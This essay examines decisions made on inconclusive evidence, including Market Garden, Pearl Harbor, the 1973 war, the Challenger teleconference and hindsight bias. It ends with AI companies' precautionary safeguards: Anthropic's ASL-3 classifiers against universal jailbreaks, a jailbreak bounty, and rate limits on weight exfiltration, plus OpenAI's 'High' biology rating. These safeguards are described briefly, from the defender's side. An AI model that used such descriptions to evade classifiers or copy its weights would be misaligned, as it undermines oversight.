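Montgomery admitted in his memoirs that he had known the panzer corps was refitting near Arnhem but had wrongly supposed that it could not fight effectively. *The Battle of Arnhem* (Leslie C., 2019), a review in the CIA's journal, likewise finds that planners knew of the panzer troops but dismissed them as greatly weakened.

The dismissal was partly right, because the two divisions had very few tanks left and hardly any tanks were near Arnhem when the British landed. Most of the tanks the paratroopers eventually fought came later from Germany or other fronts. But the survivors of the two divisions were experienced and well led. They had armoured cars, half-tracks and plenty of ammunition, and before Normandy they had trained intensively to fight airborne landings. The Germans assembled trainees, sailors, convalescents and garrison troops around them, some of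 whom were in action within 24 hours. Ritchie thinks the speed of this response probably did more than anything else to defeat the operation, and that no intelligence report could have predicted it.

Montgomery's decision depended much more on whether the panzer divisions at Arnhem could fight than on whether they were there, but nearly all the famous warnings concerned their presence. Each new report of it added little for someone who had already allowed for it and thought the divisions harmless. Evidence about the state of the surviving troops might have changed his mind, but the Allies had far less of that.

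Even in judging whether the divisions were there, his staff combined their sources badly. The British distrusted the Dutch resistance because many agents Britain had sent to the Netherlands earlier in the war had fallen into German hands, and they feared that the Germans had infiltrated the whole network (Klinkert, 2019, *Operation Market Garden*). That was a sound reason to doubt a Dutch report on its own. But the staff also had decrypts of an order sending the divisions to Arnhem. They doubted whether the divisions had obeyed it, and the Dutch were reporting that they had arrived. A German deception could explain a false Dutch report, but it would be a strange coincidence if the deception matched a secret German order.

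Williams's own view is less clear. Klinkert counts him among the officers who warned Montgomery against taking the Germans too lightly, but the surviving papers of 21st Army Group are evidence against this. In its intelligence review the day after the landings, the army group still judged that the 9th Division "cannot be in a very formidable state". Williams may have had doubts that he never put in writing.

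Other evidence mattered at least as much as the evidence of panzers, though it is much less famous. Air photographs showed the German 15th Army escaping by ferry across the Scheldt estuary, which brought thousands of men into the path of the advance. Six divisions got away in 16 days, and at least three of them fought in Market Garden. British intelligence officers accepted that some of these troops might turn up, but the plan did not change. The British intended to drive from Nijmegen to Arnhem along a single raised road across wet farmland, and the planners never consulted the Dutch staff. Leslie C. repeats the historian Antony Beevor's finding that Dutch staff college exams included a question about this route, and that any candidate who proposed going straight up the main road failed.

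### Signals and noise

In September 1944 these reports, which look almost conclusive when listed in order, arrived among many others that pointed to an easy victory. In late August Eisenhower's headquarters had reported that the German army in the west "has had it". On September 6, according to Bradley, Prince Bernhard of the Netherlands told Montgomery that the Dutch resistance saw the Germans retreating and expected little opposition. Montgomery answered that he didn't trust such reports. A commander who trusted the resistance would have received reassurance from it first and a warning a week later.

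The usual terms for this problem, "signal" and "noise", come from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor*, a 1962 study of the Japanese attack on the American fleet in Hawaii on December 7, 1941. A signal is evidence that points to a particular danger. Noise is everything else that competes for attention, including evidence that points to other dangers. According to the publisher's summary of the book, some of the useful evidence in 1941 was lost among signals of a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, bureaucracy delayed some of it, and secrecy rules kept the rest from being shared.

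The same report can be a signal for one decision and noise for another. On November 27, 1941, the US Navy sent its commanders a "war warning". Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, recounts that Navy analysts in Hawaii expected an attack on British Malaya. Japanese troops did land there, shortly before the attack on Pearl Harbor, so evidence of that landing was noise only for someone trying to protect Hawaii.

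Some of the evidence before the attack on Pearl Harbor was consistent with both danger and safety. When the Japanese carriers stopped transmitting, Edward Layton, the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, assumed that they were still in home waters, where carriers sent little radio traffic. But carriers on their way to attack would probably have been silent too, so the silence could not show which they were doing. At 7:02 on the morning of the attack, radar operators on Oahu detected a large group of aircraft. The lieutenant on duty took them for American B-17 bombers, which was plausible because a flight of B-17s was due from the mainland that morning. He could have tried to reach the aircraft by radio, but did not.

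Americans had considered an air raid on Pearl Harbor before it happened. War games had begun with one, and in December 1940 the admiral in charge of the naval district in Hawaii warned that Japan's first blow would probably be an air strike there. Yet this possibility played little part in how people read the reports of late 1941. The foreword to Wohlstetter's book blames "a poverty of expectations", meaning a habit of watching a few familiar dangers whether or not they are the likely ones.

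Better evidence can show whether a warning is real if it arrives in time. *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1965) compares the attack on Pearl Harbor with the months before the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962, American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and refugees' stories of missiles there had often been wrong. In October, a U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites while they were still under construction. The photographs were decisive because almost nothing else would have looked like that from the air. The old tanks in the Deelerwoud were weaker evidence because they would have been there whether or not II SS Panzer Corps could fight.

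Waiting for such evidence has its own risks. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a later analysis of Pearl Harbor, describes an intelligence analyst who must choose between raising the alarm now and waiting to learn more while the adversary keeps moving.

### How a settled belief absorbs contrary reports

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret ambiguous evidence as support. The standard example in intelligence work is Israel's failure to anticipate the attack by Egypt and Syria on October 6, 1973.

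Israeli intelligence relied on a set of assumptions that became known as "the Concept". The main assumption was that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike deep into Israel and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from striking back. Historians generally think this fairly described Egyptian thinking at one time. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight without waiting for those weapons, and Israeli intelligence kept relying on the Concept.

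Egypt also disguised its preparations as a routine exercise. According to Copple, its army had practised an invasion near the Suez Canal every year since the late 1960s, until Israeli analysts expected a surge of troops each autumn. About a week before the war, Egypt called up reservists for the latest exercise, and on October 4 it announced that it had sent 20,000 of them home. Israel had counted on 48 hours' warning in which to mobilise, but it began a partial call-up only on the morning of the attack.

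Some of the Israeli analysts' discounting was reasonable. If an army masses at the canal every autumn, its appearance there is weak evidence of war, as Egypt intended. The analysts' serious mistake was to treat the Concept as settled. They used it to discount every report and never counted any report against it. They also used it to decide where to look. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, watched Egypt's airfields for preparations to bomb Israel, but Egypt had planned a ground crossing that did not begin with bombing Israel.

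A belief can survive a series of warnings if each one is judged separately. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of war at 2% and receives five independent reports, each twice as likely if war is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, one report raises the chance to only about 4%, which is easy to dismiss, but all five raise it to about 40%. An analyst who explains away each report and returns to 2% before reading the next will miss their combined effect. In practice the total would be lower than 40%, though still above 2%, because a single military exercise can produce several of the reports.

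In May 1973 Israel's commanders thought an attack more likely than they did in October, but none came. According to a note in Richard Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, complained that being wrong in May had left him unable to argue effectively with the intelligence officers, and he failed to persuade his colleagues when he was right.

The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's detailed plan for the October 7, 2023, attack more than a year before it happened. The officials code-named the plan Jericho Wall, and many of them judged it beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023, an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel replied that the scenario was "totally imaginative".

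The plan was weaker evidence than it now seems, because armed groups draw up many plans that they never carry out. The exercise was stronger evidence, because a group has little reason to rehearse a plan it does not take seriously. Copple adds that officers expected Israel's likely retaliation to deter Hamas and did not allow for Hamas weighing gains and losses differently.

### Whether such failures can be abolished

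After 1973 an Israeli commission of inquiry recommended, among other things, more room for dissenting views in intelligence analysis. Betts doubted that such reforms could eliminate surprise, because the evidence is ambiguous, the people who judge it have conflicting aims, and reforms lapse as the memory of the disaster fades. He argued that the crucial mistakes in the best-known failures came more often from leaders who dismissed a correct estimate, and seldom from the people who collected the information.

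His argument is most persuasive where fixing one failure would have caused another. In the 1974 Cyprus crisis, American officials went wrong partly because they preferred the latest raw reports to considered analysis. In October 1973 they had made the opposite mistake and disregarded fresh signs of war that contradicted the finished analysis. A rule favouring either raw reports or finished analysis would have helped in one crisis and done harm in the other. Assuming the worst would have put Israel on alert in October 1973, but it would also have produced more alarms like the one in May, and so more commanders in Elazar's position.

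Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, identifies a paradox in Betts's work: major failures will happen even though accurate signals are always somewhere in the system beforehand. If that is right, an inquiry can always find a memo warning of the disaster, and finding one is very weak evidence that the organisation was unusually careless.

Betts concludes that some failures are inevitable, but this does not mean that their number is fixed. American and British intelligence warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine about three months before it began in February 2022. Copple notes that the invasion still caught France and Germany off guard because they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious. All four governments could see the same army on the border, so France and Germany could have judged the threat correctly too.

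### What knowing the outcome does to the judge

Everyone who judges Montgomery today knows how Market Garden ended. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, whose work owed much to Wohlstetter's book, measured how knowing an outcome affects judgment. A medical journal reprinted his article as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). In one experiment, students read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which could have ended in four ways. Fischhoff told one group nothing about the result and told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

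| Outcome | Average estimate by students told no outcome | Average estimate by students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate, with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

The students thought the ending they heard, true or false, was more likely than the uninformed group did. Hearing it also changed which facts in the account they considered relevant, and they were largely unaware of its influence. This effect, called hindsight bias, remained in a further experiment when Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result.

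The record since then is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of repeated studies, lists a successful 2021 replication with 890 participants and two failed replications, one from 2025. Another experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found average estimates of 61% with hindsight and 50% without it. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they had been, yet rated the outcome as less foreseeable after it happened than before. Knowing the result often shifts people's judgement, but not always by much, and it doesn't make every disaster look obvious.

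Outcome bias is a separate error, that of judging a decision by its result even when the odds at the time are not in dispute. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate medical decisions from +3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable) and gave them all the facts that the decision-maker had. In one case, a 55-year-old man with heart trouble could have an operation that would relieve his pain and probably add five years to his life, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor went ahead with the operation.

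The first experiment had only 20 students. Among other cases, each saw two versions of a doctor's decision that carried the same 8% risk. The patient survived in one version and died in the other, and the students rated the decision more highly when he survived. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with nearly 700 people and found the same bias, even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

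Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. If a surgeon's patients keep dying, the surgeon may have overlooked something that an outsider cannot see. Baron and Hershey ruled out this inference by telling the students everything the doctor knew. Most inquiries lack such complete information, so it is hard to say how much of the blame after a disaster is bias and how much is sensible inference.

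Both errors affect what an organisation learns. A failure makes an overruled warning look stronger than it was, and hardly anyone asks after a success whether the people who overruled a good warning were just lucky.

### The warnings that nobody counts

Hindsight distorts single cases. The choice of cases distorts the whole picture, because historians, journalists and commissions mostly study operations that went wrong. Suppose that 100 military operations had these results:

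| | Someone warned against it | Nobody warned against it |
|---|---|---|
| The operation failed | 9 | 1 |
| The operation succeeded | 60 | 30 |

In this invented example, 60 of the 69 operations with a warning succeeded, so hearing a warning should raise a commander's estimate of the chance of failure only from 10% to 13%. An investigator who examines only the ten failures will find a warning before nine of them, and may wrongly conclude that commanders should almost always heed warnings. Leaving out the successes makes warnings seem more informative than they are, whereas leaving the undamaged flights out of the Challenger engineers' chart obscured the link between cold and damage.

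At least one real case belongs in the bottom row. A week before the Normandy landings, Air Chief Marshal Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who commanded the Allied air forces for the invasion, urged Eisenhower to cancel the American airborne drops. Eisenhower recalled in *Crusade in Europe* (1948) that Leigh-Mallory expected to lose about half of the paratroopers and 70% of the glider troops. This warning came three and a half months before the airborne assault at Arnhem. Eisenhower went ahead because the landing at Utah Beach depended on the drops. Losses were far lower than forecast, and Leigh-Mallory later apologised for adding to Eisenhower's worries.

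In September 1944, a commander who remembered that episode had some reason to think that warnings about airborne operations tended to be exaggerated. But one false alarm is weak grounds for doubting the next warning, especially when a different person gives it on different evidence.

Betts cites the political scientist Avi Shlaim's point that a correct warning can also look like a mistake, if the enemy calls off the attack because he has lost surprise. Israel's alarm in May 1973 may have been false, or Egypt may have held back because it saw that Israel was ready, but Elazar's reputation would have suffered either way.

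A simple tally of correct forecasts is no better guide. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year worriers told him that war was coming, and he denied it each time. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He was right in almost every year, but his record was worthless for a warning service because the two years he missed brought the world wars.

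Nobody knows the true figures for any large class of go/no-go decisions. An organisation can work out its own only if it records warnings as they arrive, including those it overrules without harm.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, proposed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a method for weighing evidence that is meant to counter confirmation bias. In an introduction reproduced in *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023), Jack Davis, who also worked at the agency, describes Heuer's general aim as helping analysts compensate for the mind's limits when problems are complex and information is ambiguous.

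The analyst first lists every plausible explanation and all the evidence, including anything expected but not seen. The analyst then judges how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits all of them equally well doesn't help the analyst choose, however vivid it is. Next, the analyst tries to rule explanations out, and prefers the one with the least evidence against it to the one with the most in its favour. Finally, the analyst checks whether the conclusion depends on one or two doubtful items, and notes what future events would overturn it.

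Applied to the panzer divisions before Market Garden, the central table might have looked like this:

| Evidence | Not at Arnhem | At Arnhem, too weak to matter | At Arnhem, able to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypted messages about refitting at Arnhem | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |
| Dutch reports of panzer troops in barracks | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |
| Very heavy losses in Normandy | Fits | Fits | Fits less well |
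| Part of the 9th Division in action near Cambrai on September 2 | Fits | Fits less well | Fits |
| Photograph of old tanks in a forest | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The decrypts and the Dutch reports are strong evidence against the idea that the divisions were elsewhere, but they don't show whether the divisions could fight. The photograph doesn't help distinguish between the hypotheses. A staff that drew up such a table on September 12 would have had good reason to stop arguing about where the divisions were and look for evidence of their condition. Anyone who draws it up today knows which hypothesis was right, and that knowledge influences which evidence they include.

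Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) has done poorly in controlled tests, though its logic is attractive. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008), 24 people investigated an explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. ACH reduced confirmation bias only among participants with no professional experience of intelligence analysis.

In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 working analysts either to use this method (ACH) or to work as they liked on a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and there were signs that it made judgements less consistent and less accurate. A companion paper, *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*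 (2018) by Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, reports that ACH users were better at judging which information was useful but gave slightly less accurate answers than the other analysts.

One likely reason is that ACH, as analysts usually apply it, has no step for combining the evidence with how probable each explanation was to begin with. An analyst can fill in every cell correctly and still end up with the wrong probability. These tests used small groups and artificial problems, with no enemy trying to deceive anyone, so they don't prove that the method is useless in the field. But its advocates still lack good evidence that it makes analysts more accurate.

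Mandel and his colleagues had more success with simple arithmetic. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged several analysts' answers, which reduced the average error by 61%. A headquarters could do the same with a late report by asking several officers for separate estimates before any of them hears what the commander thinks.

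## Who has to prove what

Even careful estimates often don't settle whether a late report is right. The director of the beetle programme, who now puts the chance of disaster at 9%, cannot show that the beetles are either dangerous or safe. The decision then depends on the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial, for example, jurors who cannot tell whether the defendant is guilty must acquit.

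Go/no-go decisions can follow either of two rules. Under "go unless shown unsafe", the step goes ahead unless objectors prove that it is dangerous. Under "stop unless shown safe", the step waits until its supporters prove that it is safe.

Suppose the ministry will release the beetles unless somebody shows with 90% confidence that they are harmful. It will then release them even if the chance of disaster is as high as 90%. If it instead requires 99% confidence that they are harmless before releasing them, it will hold them back whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. When the chance is between 1% and 90%, the two rules lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence.

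That gap exists only because both rules require near certainty. If the ministry asked whether the chance of disaster was above or below the 4.4% stopping threshold, it would hardly matter which side had the burden of proof. But people seldom argue about launches this way. They ask for proof, and the side that has to supply it usually loses.

### The teleconference of January 27, 1986

The best-documented case is the argument over the Challenger's O-rings the night before launch, which the participants described to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

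NASA had called off a launch attempt on January 27 because of crosswinds and planned to try again at 9:38 the next morning. That afternoon Robert Ebeling, an engineer at Morton Thiokol's plant in Utah, learned how cold the Florida night would be and called his colleagues together. The forecast alarmed them because it was far below any temperature in their flight records. Ebeling telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center, who asked for a conference call with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. McDonald insisted that Thiokol's engineers, not its programme managers, make the recommendation.

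The main call began at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, with some 30 people taking part. Roger Boisjoly explained that when a booster ignites, the pressure bends each joint and widens the gap the O-rings have to fill. For about the first 170 milliseconds, the backup ring could probably seal the joint if the primary ring did not, but after that its chances were worse. Cold rubber is stiff and moves slowly, so the primary ring might still be leaking when the backup could no longer take over.

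Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, asked Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Mulloy explained why he disagreed with the engineers. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch over its objection. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation not to launch.

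Instead, Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the break lasted about half an hour. In Utah, Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive present, said the managers would have to decide. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing. Thompson sketched the joint on a notepad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from the coldest flight. Both gave up when they saw nobody was listening. The managers took some comfort from tests in which an O-ring had still sealed after engineers cut an eighth of an inch out of it. Mason told Lund to put on his "management hat", and the four managers agreed to recommend launching. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching.

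At about 11 p.m. Kilminster rejoined the call and read out Thiokol's new position. He said that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that the company recommended a launch. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

NASA wanted the recommendation in writing. McDonald refused to sign it, so Kilminster did. Mulloy later testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature, and that Kilminster signed all such papers anyway. But during the break McDonald had told the NASA managers at Kennedy that, if the flight went wrong, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved it.

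### NASA's side of the argument

The NASA managers had reasonable grounds to doubt the engineers. McDonald himself told the commission that the second-worst leak of hot gas past a primary O-ring in these joints had occurred on one of the warmest flights, at 75°F. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger when asked. In two tests at 30°F, an O-ring had sealed under pressure that rose as quickly as in a real motor. Hardy believed that the backup ring would already be in position to seal if the primary leaked. Just before the break, McDonald had asked his colleagues in Utah to consider that point, which Hardy took as support for launching.

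Mulloy also objected to the 53°F limit. It was only the temperature of the coldest previous flight, and nobody claimed that the joints became dangerous at 52°F. NASA's launch rules contained no limit on joint temperature, and shuttles had flown successfully under those rules 24 times. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might prevent NASA from launching until April.

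Some of this was weaker than it sounded. The tests at 30°F used an O-ring and groove in a laboratory device, not a real joint. The coldest full-motor firing Mulloy knew of was at 40°F, and technicians had smoothed the protective putty in its joints beforehand. Hardy's confidence in the backup ring depended on timing, which Boisjoly expected the cold to change. NASA itself had listed the joint since 1982 as a critical part with no dependable backup.

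Still, Mulloy and Hardy were right that the evidence was inconclusive, and the engineers did not claim otherwise. The two sides disagreed about what to do as a result.

### A demand that nobody could meet

Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its motors were ready to fly. Lund testified that the roles switched that night, and his team looked for a way to prove that the motor would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. He did not notice the change until several days after the meeting. Boisjoly noticed it during the meeting from the tone of the comments on the call.

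Mulloy denied pressuring anyone and said he always probed the basis of a contractor's recommendation. Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before many other launches. Both may well have been sincere, because nobody had announced a new rule. Tough questions are a good way to test a claim that something is safe, but when managers put them to people warning of danger, every gap in the data counted in favour of launching.

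The burden of proof may not fully explain the decision. Thiokol faced a $10 million penalty if its boosters delayed a launch, and its $800 million contract was due for renewal that year, according to The Public's Radio. Mason said the remarks from Marshall made little difference to him. Perhaps the managers wanted to approve the launch and found the lack of proof a convenient reason, though it could only serve as a reason if the objectors had the burden of proof.

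Brian Russell, a programme manager at Thiokol who opposed the launch, explained in the same 2026 article why the engineers could not have won. They were arguing that the cold made a failure much more likely, but to prove that the launch was unsafe they would have had to show that the O-rings were going to fail. "You just can't," he said. Even the 13% chance of disaster that statisticians later estimated would not have been enough, because a launch with that risk will probably succeed.

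Even the accident did not prove that every cold O-ring would fail. Richard Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly at a hearing that five of the six joints held, so Boisjoly would have been wrong if he had predicted that all of them would fail. NASA engineers faced a similar demand for proof in 2003, during the last flight of the shuttle Columbia.

### Why the burden should lie on those who want to go

Both Lund and Boisjoly thought that the usual arrangement, in which the contractor had to show that it was ready, was the right one. The argument for it can be set out in steps:

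1. Deciders sometimes have to choose while the evidence is inconclusive, so they need a rule for those cases.
2. If a step is irreversible and the possible loss is far greater than the harm from waiting, it is much worse to go ahead wrongly than to stop wrongly.
3. The stopping threshold is then low, and a serious warning that nobody has resolved will usually leave the chance of disaster above it.
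4. The people who want to go usually control the tests, the money and the schedule, so they can get the missing evidence more easily than the objectors can.
5. In such cases, therefore, inconclusive evidence should mean stop, and the people who want to go should have to supply the evidence of safety.

This only works for the cases it describes. A rule that put the burden of proof on those who wanted to go would have served Eisenhower badly in June 1944, when postponing a second time was itself dangerous. An unresolved doubt also doesn't always leave the risk above the threshold, because a vague worry about a well-tested step may barely change an estimate that was already very small.

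Who can get the evidence also matters. Boisjoly and Thompson had been trying since October to get more data on how well cold O-rings spring back into shape. When participants at the teleconference asked them for data to support their claim, they had to answer that they had no more. Under "go unless shown unsafe", an organisation can avoid a result that would make it stop by not running the test. If those who want to go must show that it is safe, they have a good reason to run the test.

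When the people who want to launch have to prove that it is safe, they produce the evidence themselves and want it to support launching, so someone else has to check it.

### Whether the rule would stop everything

Nobody can prove that a launch is safe. Every shuttle flight carried some chance of failure, and if Feynman's figure of roughly 1 in 100 was about right, a rule requiring proof of safety would have permanently grounded the shuttle. Under such a rule, any engineer could have stopped any launch by raising a doubt, and the shuttle had many critical parts to raise doubts about.

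This is a decisive objection to demanding certainty. But Russell made the same complaint from the other side, and both have the same answer. The people making the decision should settle in advance what evidence will be enough, and ask for more when the possible loss is greater.

For example, the ministry could announce before the enclosure trial that it will release the beetles if they lay no eggs on beans there. The trial detects nine out of ten harmful species. Assuming harmless species always pass, a pass would lower the chance that the beetles are harmful from 9% to about 1%. That is below the 4.4% threshold, so the ministry could release them even though nobody has proved that they are safe.

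At the 0.44% threshold for a $5 billion loss, passing one trial would not be enough. If the species also passed a different kind of trial, one that detects 90% of the harmful species the first misses, the chance that it is harmful would fall to about 0.1%, and the release could go ahead.

This should be settled early, because people who already know the result and which decision they want can nearly always find a reason why the evidence is or isn't good enough. Mulloy had a point when he objected to a new limit on the eve of a launch, but the mistake was not settling the question in the previous year. Boisjoly argues in *Ethical Decisions* that events from January 1985 onwards should have stopped the flights, or at least led to a rule against launching below 53°F. Nobody had written a limit, so NASA's launch rules allowed a joint of any temperature. If the 53°F rule had existed, the forecast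 alone would have delayed the launch, probably by a few days.

The standard also has to measure the right thing. McDonald believed the motor was supposed to be qualified for temperatures from 40°F to 90°F, and could not see how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the propellant's average temperature, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine". That much propellant would cool by only a few degrees in several hours of extreme cold, so its temperature did not indicate the condition of a thin rubber ring.

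### "Cannot rule out" as a standard for AI

AI companies have applied a form of "stop unless shown safe" to dangerous abilities. A company that follows this rule strengthens its safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, without waiting for proof. Anthropic explained in 2025 that its policy at the time required the stronger safeguards both for a model that had reached a threshold and for one it had not yet found to be far enough below it.

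Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes "rule-out" tests from "rule-in" tests. The company can be confident that a model lacks a dangerous ability if it does badly on a rule-out test, and can conclude that it has the ability if it does well on a rule-in test. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually involve measuring how much the model helps real people. A model can easily do too well on the rule-out tests for the company to dismiss the danger, but not well enough on the rule-in tests to confirm it.

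### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4

That happened with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The threshold in question was the ability to give significant help to people with basic scientific training who wanted to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic concentrated on biological weapons, and its results were mixed:

| Test | Marks fixed beforehand | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
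|---|---|---|
| How much the model improved people's plans for obtaining a biological weapon | Up to 2.8 times: acceptable. 5 times or more: significant extra risk | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task | Below 50%: ruled out. Above 80%: ruled in | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Same marks | 72% |
| Bioweapons questions on which the model beat experts | 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

In the planning test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. Everyone made at least one critical mistake.

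The improvement of 2.53 times was within the limit that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it too close to that limit to rule out the danger. This was sensible because the groups were so small. Each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so the true improvement could have been as little as 1.3 times or more than 6 times. Anthropic also did not know how well a written plan predicts success in a laboratory, where a novice might lack practical skills that no chatbot can teach.

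Outside specialists' judgments were more consistent than the numbers. Several told Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 was different in kind from any model they had tested, though it still made errors that would have caused many attackers to fail. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2025 article for TIME. He said the company was not claiming to know that the model was dangerous, but wanted to "bias towards caution" when it could not rule out the risk.

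Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which has stricter protections than the company had used for any earlier model. The decision was provisional, and Anthropic could return to the previous level, ASL-2, if further tests showed the model was below the ASL-3 threshold.

Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, at ASL-2. The model scored 55% and 64% on the two virology tasks, and only scores below the threshold would have ruled out the danger. Anthropic relied instead on the model's weaker results on other tests, including only a 1.7-fold improvement in the planning test. Deciding whether the danger could be ruled out was therefore partly a matter of judgement, even though the thresholds were fixed beforehand.

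Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company put on Claude Opus 4. Separate AI models, called classifiers, checked what users typed and what the model wrote, and blocked material that could help someone make a biological weapon. The main target was the universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past all of a model's safeguards. Slower software looked for attacks the classifiers had missed, and Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who found universal jailbreaks. Vetted users with legitimate work in the field could ask for exemptions.

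The company also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. Access to the weights now required a second person's approval, and Anthropic began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that limited speed, and staff might notice.

These protections needed what Anthropic called a moderate amount of extra computing power, and the classifiers sometimes blocked harmless requests. Security and related work occupied 5.2% of the company's employees, just above the 5% minimum it had expected ASL-3 to require. One researcher received $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic then fixed.

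All of this probably harmed the business much less than a long delay would have. Anthropic had started preparing the safeguards after its previous model, before it knew whether it would need them, so it could release Claude Opus 4 with them in place. The rule allowed this even though the company could not rule out the danger. If the safeguards had not been ready, it would have held up the release, and the argument inside the company might have been much harder.

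### OpenAI's biology rating

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. It rates a model's ability in biology as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June 2025, executives told Axios that they expected some successors of OpenAI's o3 model to reach this threshold (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* quotes a statement that the company did not want to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing its safeguards.

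On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and run code for its users. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system met the threshold for High capability, but treated it as High anyway. An employee quoted by Fortune (2025) thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without strong safeguards.

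The test results were again mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on one set of virology questions. But it correctly answered four of ten hard questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, while o3 averaged 1.5.

OpenAI had a good reason for the High rating. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and the new system was only slightly better. A company that compares each model only with the one before will see only small improvements, and may cross the threshold without noticing. OpenAI later gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary rating and has also treated more recent models, such as GPT-5.5, as High.

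### Whether the safeguards are enough

The "cannot rule out" standard determines which safeguards a model gets, but not whether they will work, so the question of who bears the burden of proof comes up again. A company could release the model unless someone shows that the safeguards fail, or wait until it has shown that they work.

Both companies accepted the burden of proof in writing. In a footnote quoted by BGR, OpenAI promised not to release a High model until it was confident it had sufficiently reduced the risks. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required the company to show, by having experts attack the system, that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent help with a catastrophe. It also required Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk was acceptable. But the standard did not set how many hours the experts should spend or what result would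 count as a pass. Anthropic concluded that it had met the standard, while expecting that the first version of its safeguards would "almost certainly not be perfect".

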